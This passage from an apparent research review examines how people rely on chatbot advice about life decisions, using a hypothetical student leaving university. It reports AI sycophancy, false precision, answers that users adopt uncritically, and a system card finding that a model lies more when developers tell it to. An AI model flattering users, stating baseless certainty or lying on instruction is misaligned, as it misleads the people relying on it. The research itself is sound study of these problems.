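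With more facts in the question, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about one point below the score from the judge that couldn't see the profile. Scores for medium-vulnerability clients rose very little. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, largely because the two rankings were so similar. On average, they shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

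That overlap suggests that people know which facts matter, but the method probably overstates how many they would think of unprompted, because the users were choosing from a list. The student, who never thought to mention her grant, might well have done so if someone had shown her the word "debt".

The experiment also stopped after one message and one reply, so the models could not ask for more information. It shows that volunteering up to five facts is not enough to close the gap, but it does not show how far a chatbot could close it by asking good questions.

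The exact scores should be treated with caution because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts. They take the consistent pattern across three models and two domains as preliminary evidence that the judge was reliable. But o3 judged every answer, so if it tends to mark any answer down once it reads that someone is poor and ill, that bias would also produce a consistent pattern. The study also included no questions about careers or education. The student's decision involves money, so the finding probably applies to some extent, but nobody has measured how much.

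### When people hand over their judgement

Sharma and colleagues looked for a more serious problem in real use. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of what they call situational disempowerment. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. In a summary of the research, Anthropic illustrates this with a person who is deciding whether to quit a job:

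- *Reality distortion*: Claude leads them to a false belief about how well suited they are to other work.
- *Value judgement distortion*: they start to put pay or job titles first, although they really care more about creative fulfilment.
- *Action distortion*: they send a cover letter that Claude wrote, which stresses qualifications they aren't confident in instead of what actually motivates them.

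Under this definition, people can take advice, and even defer to someone else, as long as the result fits their own values. But those values rarely appear in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. After screening out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, they had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the rest from "none" to "severe". The approximate rates were as follows.

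| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

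The milder categories are more relevant to moderate-risk advice. Action distortion is severe when someone hands over many decisions in different parts of their life, moderate when they regularly delegate significant but isolated decisions, and mild when they ask for input but keep authority. A student who asks one anxious question about her degree would probably count as mild, or perhaps not be counted at all, even if she then did exactly what Claude suggested.

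The ratings are also less exact than they may appear in the table. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a mild or severe one.

The rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health and wellness, and below 1% in those about education and careers. Education and careers was a very broad category, covering about 38% of all conversations. Much of it was presumably help with homework, essays and CVs, where people have few personal decisions to hand over. The rate among people asking whether to leave a degree could be much higher. Careers were also the second most common subject of action distortion, after personal relationships.

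In most of these conversations, users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted Claude's answer with little argument, rather than being pushed towards something they had resisted. The risk was higher when people were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. An autonomy prompt would have to interrupt an exchange that the user wants, which helps explain why companies may find such prompts unattractive.

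User ratings are consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversation highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

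Ratings like these can influence training. Developers often decide which replies to reward by using a preference model, which predicts the replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial messages designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

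Among conversations that users rated, those with disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Confidence without grounds

Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing with them too much. The next most common problem was false precision, Sharma and colleagues' term for giving a specific answer to something nobody could know. Outright invention was much rarer. In some of the worst conversations, Claude divided the blame for a dispute into percentages, or gave people odds on their romantic prospects and told them to wait three or four hours before replying to a message.

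So giving a number can be part of the problem. These distortions were most often about what other people were thinking, and often about future events. The student's message could prompt both kinds, since she believes her tutor has given up on her and wants to know how the job will turn out. If a chatbot told her there was an 85% chance that her tutor had lost interest, it would be stating its confidence with no evidence beyond her own account.

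Anthropic has begun to monitor honesty and respect for users' autonomy in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The results on honesty are mixed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often lies when a developer tells it to, if it judges the lie to be fairly harmless.

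When answering factual questions from memory, the model declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Its net score was lower, but by less than the margin of error. Someone asking how long a university holds a place would therefore get "I don't know" less often and a wrong deadline more often.

Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model's results on user wellbeing as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. Such comparisons can show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, but not how often it gives a particular person poor guidance. Anthropic similarly says that the scores from its automated behavioural audit, in which one model tests another in about 4,100 simulated sessions, are mainly useful for comparing models because they depend on which scenarios the company chose.

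### After the conversation ends

Sharma and colleagues found some people who had apparently acted on what Claude told them. Signs that someone had adopted and acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it, with "it wasn't me" a recurring complaint.

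These figures are probably far too low, because they include only people who mentioned the consequences in the same conversation. Someone who sends an angry text can report the result within minutes, but a student who leaves university in June and regrets it the following spring is unlikely to find the old chat and say so. Relationship advice also looks worse than career advice in these figures because its failures show up sooner.

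The researchers also examined each conversation separately. If the student asked ten questions in ten chats over two weeks, each one might look like a reasonable request for information, even if by the end she had stopped thinking about the decision herself.

It is just as hard to tell what the advice replaced. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned that they had also sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. The other 78% may have done so without mentioning it. A chatbot that flatters even one person in ten could leave the student worse off if she would otherwise have seen a good careers adviser, but it might be an improvement if she would otherwise have asked an impatient friend or nobody at all.

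Anthropic proposes to follow up with people after Claude gives them guidance. Researchers could learn from interviews what people did and whether they were happy with it, but people are poor judges of what they would have done without the advice. To measure that, researchers would need to randomly assign people to receive the advice or not, then compare the two groups.

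## Experiments on how far people follow wrong AI advice

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly decide who gets AI advice. They can also pick questions with known answers, give people wrong advice on purpose and count how many follow it. But the decisions are small, usually a quiz answer or a bet worth a few cents.

### How researchers measure reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is something people do. A student may distrust a chatbot and still take its advice because she is short of time. Researchers therefore measure reliance by recording people's choices. In the standard design, a participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer.

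When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose the student thinks she has a 40% chance of still being in the job after eighteen months. The chatbot's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 55%. She has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had fully adopted it.

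When the answer is a choice, researchers can use the switch fraction, which is the share of people who change to the recommended option among those who first chose something else. If ten students plan to stay at university, a chatbot tells them all to leave, and six decide to leave, the switch fraction is 0.6.

Neither number shows whether changing the estimate was wise. The student's move from 40% to 55% cut her error from 30 points to 15 if 70% of comparable hires last eighteen months, but raised it from 10 points to 25 if only 30% do.

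Combining good and bad advice in one figure causes a similar problem. If two of ten answers are bad and the student follows eight, she may have rejected both bad answers, or she may have followed them and rejected two good ones. She follows 80% of the advice either way, so researchers need to score good and bad advice separately.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. Nobody answered before seeing the advice, so its effect is the difference between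 the groups with and without AI.

| Outcome, with no money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer (one experiment, 310 people) | 44% | 3% |
| Answered correctly (pooled across experiments) | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 (another experiment) | 29.6 | 75.9 |

The share who declined without AI ranged from 17% to 44% across experiments, but with AI it was never above 6% when no money was at stake.

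The fall in accuracy is more worrying than the fall in "I don't know". People with AI gave about 18 fewer correct answers per hundred. If they had used it only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have made more mistakes but kept the answers they already had. They also judged their own knowledge less accurately. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI reported an average confidence of 30 and were right 28% of the time, so as a group they judged their knowledge accurately. Those with AI reported 76 and were right 10% of the time.

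In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. When they could choose whether to consult the AI, they did so slightly less often, for example on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Among people with AI, accuracy rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. When each question came with an on-screen reminder of the payments, the share who declined to answer also rose, from 1–2% to 7–8%. Accuracy and the share who declined both remained well below the levels for people without AI. The results were much the same when the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines.

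Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading chatbots, the chatbots were frequently right on all but the hardest question. Someone used to such chatbots could reasonably expect an AI to know the colour of a football shirt. The experiments therefore show how much people lose when that expectation is mistaken, but they are weaker evidence that it was foolish. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

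### Puzzles and "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested both right and wrong advice, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead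 of working one out.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 31.5% when the available advice was wrong, and this drop of about 14 percentage points is a better measure of the harm. The 31.5% includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If those who did open it would otherwise have done as well as the group without a chatbot, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 27 points.

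Access to the chatbot also raised people's overall confidence from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave offered half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right.

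| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved, with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved, with right advice available | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved, with wrong advice available | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Appropriate reliance improved, because people rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. But they still followed wrong advice more than half the time. They also did much worse on the puzzle when wrong advice was available than equally motivated people did without a chatbot.

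The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters for the student because she has a far stronger incentive than 20 cents to get her decision right, but she won't learn within seconds whether the advice was good.

### Disliking AI doesn't protect people from it

Many people say they would rather take advice from a human. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 716 people which kind of adviser they preferred, then had them play an investment game with either AI or human advice over 26 or 32 rounds. People made similar use of both kinds of advice, even if they preferred humans. But those with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they favoured.

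*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even larger gap between what people say and do. In three experiments with 1,176 participants, people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional.

The evidence is mixed. In an experiment with 384 people at the London School of Economics, Roberts found that they gave more weight to advice labelled as human, but only when it recommended investing less than they had planned. The label may matter less once people read what a chatbot writes. A student who says she would never let a chatbot run her life could still be influenced by its answer.

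People also follow AI advice when they have the information to see that it is wrong. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered people two imaginary index funds, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), the study had 3,700 participants, and the share choosing the better fund fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot promoted the worse one. The share rose by more than 20 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the better fund. Human advisers paid to persuade people had significantly less influence.

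In one version, Greubel and colleagues told people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in the choice, but this did not weaken the chatbot's influence. The disclosure gave people a general reason for suspicion, but it didn't point them to a particular claim to doubt, which is what a stated confidence is meant to do.

### When the advice contradicts a person's own prediction

AI advice doesn't always make people more confident. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. After a short conversation, each participant gave another player some money and predicted how much that player had given in return. They rated their confidence in the prediction, saw an estimate labelled as coming from AI, and then made a final prediction. The researchers had made up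 the estimate, setting it above or below the participant's own.

People were less confident after receiving the advice, and confidence fell further among those who rejected it. A student could therefore stick to her own judgement but be less confident in it. Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show how much confidence would have fallen if people had thought about the question twice without advice.

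Some participants were more confident when their own predictions were more accurate. Within this group, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. This is roughly appropriate reliance for people who can't check the advice, since those with less reliable predictions have more to gain from a second opinion.

The results may differ from those for the film questions because Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already committed to a prediction before they saw the AI's advice, so they noticed that it disagreed. Many people facing a film question had no answer in mind, and the AI supplied one. If this explanation is right, asking the student what she thinks before the chatbot answers could make her less likely to defer. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

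### What carries over to the student

The film questions are a fairly good model for one part of her problem. Her university's rule about holding places is an obscure detail that a chatbot may well get wrong. Without a chatbot, she would know that she didn't know the rule and would email the registry. If a chatbot confidently tells her "two years", she may not feel the doubt that would have made her check.

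They are a poor model for "you can afford to leave", because the student knows her bank balance and the chatbot doesn't, whereas the film participants usually knew little about the answer. Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment is closer, because its participants had talked to the person whose behaviour they were predicting. It gives some hope that people keep to a judgement when they have good grounds for it. But the choice between the two funds shows that having the relevant facts is not always enough. The student also has to realise which facts matter, and she didn't realise that her grant did.

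She has more time than the participants had, and she can ask her parents or a careers adviser. That should help, but just questioning the chatbot may not. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's replies while 77 people used it for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. Some people hesitated over a false claim and asked the chatbot about it, but still accepted it. The set-up encouraged reliance, since the researchers told people to use the chatbot and set time limits that were hard to meet without one.

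The standard measures also miss sycophancy. Suppose the student already leans towards leaving and the chatbot agrees with her. The switch fraction excludes her because she has nothing to switch to, and her weight of advice can't be calculated because the distance between her first answer and the advice is zero. Yet the chatbot may have turned a passing mood into a firm decision. To detect this, researchers would have to measure how much surer she became, or whether she stopped looking for other opinions.

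An experimenter can put a false deadline in a chatbot's advice and see whether students repeat it, but there is no correct answer against which to check advice such as "you should leave". Ibrahim and colleagues note that this makes overreliance harder to detect in life choices, where it may matter more.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

Shaw and Nave's results also show how much people lose through underreliance, or not using advice that would have helped. When the chatbot had the right answer, people solved only 71.0% of the puzzles, largely because they often didn't ask it. If they had always asked and followed the answer as often as those who did ask, they would have solved about 93%. They therefore lost about 22 points by not using good advice, compared with 14 points from having access to bad advice.

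If people still consulted and followed it at the same rates, a chatbot would help them on average if it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. With one that was right on 80%, they would solve about 63%, compared with 46% on their own.

Investors' records suggest that good AI advice also helps outside puzzles. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied American investors who began using an AI assistant. Adopting it raised the share of their investments in index funds, relative to individual stocks, by 7.6 percentage points and reduced the expected return they were losing through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points. Experiments with a large German savings bank, which HEC Paris summarises, suggest that AI advice can lead to better investment outcomes when a banker is involved, because customers feel more comfortable with the decision.

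Averages like these give every mistake the same weight. If the student accepts eight useful suggestions about revision and interviews, and one false statement about how long her university will hold her place, the false statement could easily do her more harm than the suggestions do good. She can be relaxed about the small questions if she checks the few answers that affect decisions she couldn't easily reverse.

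## Experiments on whether people use the confidence an AI states

A chatbot that marked its doubtful answers might have misled fewer people in the experiments with film questions and puzzles. But stated confidence protects someone only if four things happen in order. Suppose the chatbot tells the student that her university will "probably" hold her place for two years.

1. The model's confidence has to be informative, which means lower for answers that are more often wrong.
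2. The word "probably" has to convey that confidence.
3. The student has to notice the word and understand it roughly as intended.
4. She has to make a better decision because of it, for example by emailing the registry before she resigns her place.

If any of these steps fails, the hedge doesn't help her. Training methods mostly address the first step and part of the second. Experiments with readers test the rest, and some leave out the first step by attaching hedges to answers at random.

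### How much of the model's confidence reaches the reader

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the second and third steps. They took answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and worked out each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. They showed 301 Americans the questions with the models' answers and explanations, but not the confidence figures, and asked them to judge how likely each answer was to be right.

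They measured two gaps between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference between how sure people are of an answer and how sure the model is. The discrimination gap is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than people's confidence does. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them even more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A student may therefore find six paragraphs on why she should leave her degree more convincing than two, whatever they contain.

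In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each explanation, with three levels of certainty and three lengths. In cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps were narrower. Readers can therefore recognize a model's uncertainty if the wording expresses it. In an interview with UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers said developers could train models to match their wording to their confidence.

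The choice of questions made the overestimation larger than it would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Most participants also knew too little about the subjects to judge the answers themselves. The student knows far more about her own finances than these participants knew about the exam questions, so an explanation may sway her less on that subject.

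### What readers take from "very likely"

People respond to strong differences in wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% when it began with "I am certain it's". Finer distinctions are less dependable. People relied on answers beginning with "I'm pretty sure it's" only 52% of the time, although few people could say how "pretty sure" differs from "fairly sure". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so this 16-point gap may be partly chance.

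A reader who understands a phrase can also be misled if the model uses it differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined earlier research on how people interpret 115 expressions of uncertainty into one set of values. They fitted a second set to how often GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right when it used each expression.

| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Value fitted to GPT-4o's results |
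|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

On these figures, GPT-4o's "I think" was a better sign than its "very likely", the reverse of what a reader would assume. The exact values deserve little weight. Plain "likely" came out at zero and several other phrases shared identical values, which suggests that the model used some phrases too rarely for a good estimate. The figures also describe one model on one set of questions, and Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a model's hedges varies from task to task.

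How much confidence people read into an answer may also depend on the language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages what range of confidence they read into 80 AI-written answers per language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain answers higher figures than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers gave the most certain answers lower ones. Each language had only seven to ten raters, and a model had written the phrases separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the phrases rather than the readers. But Terranova and colleagues also excluded raters whose figures seemed implausible, including three of the ten Hindi speakers, which may have hidden some real disagreement.

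Even a single reader takes a hedge to mean a range of probabilities, and the English speakers' ranges were 23 percentage points wide on average. If the student takes "probably" to mean anything from 55% to 78%, she can learn little more from it than that there is some doubt about the two-year limit.

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight young chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a figure to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. One said that high confidence would mean the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. That reading is dangerous because a figure meant to help her decide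 what to check would lead her to stop checking.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured whether an AI's hedges improve people's answers. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. It never hedged for one of these groups. For the other two, it hedged half its answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

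People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the AI, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than those who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, none of them statistically significant.

This is the most encouraging result for the safeguard, but it isn't evidence that people can use calibrated confidence. Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest. The hedges worked as a general reminder to be careful with a system that was wrong half the time. If the system had been right nine times out of ten, the same random hedges might have led people to distrust many good answers. Hedges that matched the model's accuracy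 should do better than random ones, but this experiment couldn't measure how much better.

### One score, several scores or highlighted words

A long reply can contain solid facts and wild guesses, so a single figure for all of it may hide the part that matters. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed displays help. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions similar to those in Kim's experiment, with an AI that was again right on half. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty. The others saw one of three displays:

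- a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the argument with a score for each step
- the answer with its uncertain words shaded red, darker for more uncertainty

People could also click on links in the AI's answer or search the web.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
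| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed how often people were right. Shading the words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and agreement rose both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Perhaps the many unshaded words reassured people.

The step-by-step display had a different drawback in that people checked less. Those who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The display also made people less confident in their own answers, but this did not lead them to check more.

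The scores were probably poorly calibrated. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted a realistic display, so they used scores from current methods without testing their calibration. Some participants noticed that the AI's certainty didn't match the quality of its answers. The experiment is a fair test of what a company could easily add to a chatbot today, but it can't rule out that well-calibrated scores would help. It also can't separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the design, because each display had its own graphics and way of calculating uncertainty.

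Other research on highlighting is similarly mixed. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers, and another in which programmers worked faster when software highlighted the code they were likely to need to edit. The student can't test a highlighted sentence about her career the way a programmer can test a highlighted line by running the code.

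None of these studies compared words, numbers and highlighting using the same well-calibrated confidence, so the best format remains uncertain. Numbers are precise, and most of Warren's interviewees preferred them to labels such as "high". But Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of open models and found that the percentages the models wrote were less well calibrated than their verbal hedges. The models also favoured round figures such as 25%, 50% and 75%. For a claim like the two-year limit, a sensible compromise would be for the AI to say what it is unsure about and what to do: "I'm not sure about the two years, so check with the registry." She can act on that without deciding whether "not sure" means 40% or 60%.

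### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

The rest of a reply can also weaken the effect of a hedge. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each problem came with an AI's answer, which was correct for half of them, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether the answer was right. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

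| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less clear-cut. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only four, so people judged slightly better with it than with no explanation. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with both the full reasoning and the two-sided explanation. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so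 the seven-point drop in accepting wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

The helpfulness ratings are a better reason for concern. Participants who said the model's reasoning had helped them understand its answer accepted that answer 87% of the time, but their judgements were right only 56% of the time. If the student finishes a reply thinking "now I understand why I should leave", that feeling is poor evidence that the advice is good.

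### Trust without better decisions

Some researchers doubt that confidence displays can improve decisions. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, who found that showing an AI's confidence brought people's trust in the AI closer to its accuracy but didn't make their decisions more accurate. This was because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the AI's confidence in them was similar.

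An example shows when this objection holds. Suppose a perfectly calibrated chatbot gives the student 100 factual answers, 50 at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. On average, 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. If she knows nothing about the subject and can only believe or reject each answer, she should believe them all, because even the 60% answers are more likely to be right than wrong. She ends up with about 75 correct beliefs whether or not she sees the confidence figures. She can infer from the 60% figure that about 20 of those 50 answers are wrong, but not which ones.

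Now suppose she has time to check 50 of the answers with someone who knows. Without the figures, she has to choose at random, and she gets 87.5 correct answers on average (the 50 she checked plus three-quarters of the rest). With the figures, she can check all the 60% answers and accept the others, which raises the average to 95. The display helps because it shows her which answers are most worth checking. It would also help if she already knew enough to answer the 60% questions more accurately than the chatbot.

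So the objection is correct when people have only the AI's answer to go on, and much weaker when they can check it. Villavicencio's participants could check, and those who saw a single score aimed their checking fairly well. They reported using a web search for 51% of the questions the AI got wrong and 40% of those it got right. But they didn't answer more questions correctly, probably because the questions were hard even with a search engine. One participant who described searching carefully and feeling very confident got only half of the answers right.

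The student's question about her university place is easier to settle, since one email to the registry would answer it. A hedge in the model's answer could therefore help her more than the medical experiments suggest, as long as the model hedges when it is likely to be wrong.

The main experiments differ in whether the confidence was informative and whether people made a decision, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

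| Study | Did the display carry information about accuracy? | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Yes, when the wording matched the model's confidence | How likely people thought each answer was to be right | People's judgements moved closer to the model's |
| Kim and colleagues | No, the hedges were random | Answers to medical questions | More right answers with first-person hedges |
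| Villavicencio and colleagues | Doubtful, since nobody checked the calibration | Answers to medical questions, and checking | No significant change in accuracy |
| Warren and colleagues | No, right and wrong answers had the same labels | Impressions of a chatbot | Small changes |

None of them combined confidence that was known to be well calibrated with a measurement of whether people decided better because of it.

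### How much weight people give to an adviser's reliability

Several results suggest that people give too little weight to an adviser's reliability when deciding how far to follow its advice. After their interviews, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots indicated high or low confidence, in one version with a figure of 85% or 30%. Across all the versions, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the screenshot indicated high confidence and 3.62 when it indicated low confidence. If people had taken 85% and 30% at face value, their ratings would have differed much more.

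Their caution may have been reasonable, because they had no evidence that the labels were reliable. The labels were in fact unreliable, since Warren and colleagues had put them on right and wrong answers alike. Each person also saw only one label and had nothing to compare it to. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could learn that the answers it gives with 60% confidence are often wrong.

Greubel and colleagues' experiment with index funds is closer to a test of known reliability, since knowing about the bank's own interest did not make people discount the chatbot's advice more. A more direct test would show people an adviser's track record, vary how good that record was, and measure how much they changed their answers.

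By contrast, one visible mistake has a large effect. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot had been right, average trust rose by 0.45 points when it was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong, and the labels no longer made a significant difference. Trust fell furthest after a confident mistake. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious labels may be preferable, because people mind a confident error more than a hesitant right answer. This gives companies another incentive to hedge too much. A chatbot that said its answers were 60% likely to be right when they were 85% likely would protect its reputation, but it would send the student to check things she could safely have believed.

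### Confidence in advice about a degree or a job

None of these studies tested confidence statements on advice about education, careers or wellbeing. Participants judged exam and trivia questions, medical facts and the care of a snake plant, all of which had a right answer. The nearest evidence is about what people want. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, and 58% said the same about relationship and family advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among their least common ways of checking its answers.

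The results probably carry over best to facts such as the university's deadline, which resemble the medical questions but are easier to check. The student can't check a forecast, such as a 60% chance of still having the job after eighteen months, but she can use it to decide how much protection she needs. At 60%, it would be sensible to get a year's leave in writing and keep some savings, whereas at 95% she might not bother. An experiment could measure whether people take such precautions when the stated odds are poor, even if nobody finds out whether leaving was the right choice.

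## Prompts that leave the decision with the user, and experiments on them

If the chatbot hedges its claim about the two-year limit, the student knows which fact to check, but she may still let the chatbot decide whether she leaves. Developers use autonomy prompts to prevent that, either by getting her to do some of the thinking or by adding a step between the advice and any irreversible action.

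### Seven designs

A developer can put an autonomy prompt in the system prompt, a single reply or the interface. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A reply can include a question or a suggestion, sometimes because the user asked for one. The interface is the software around the model, such as an app's buttons and text boxes.

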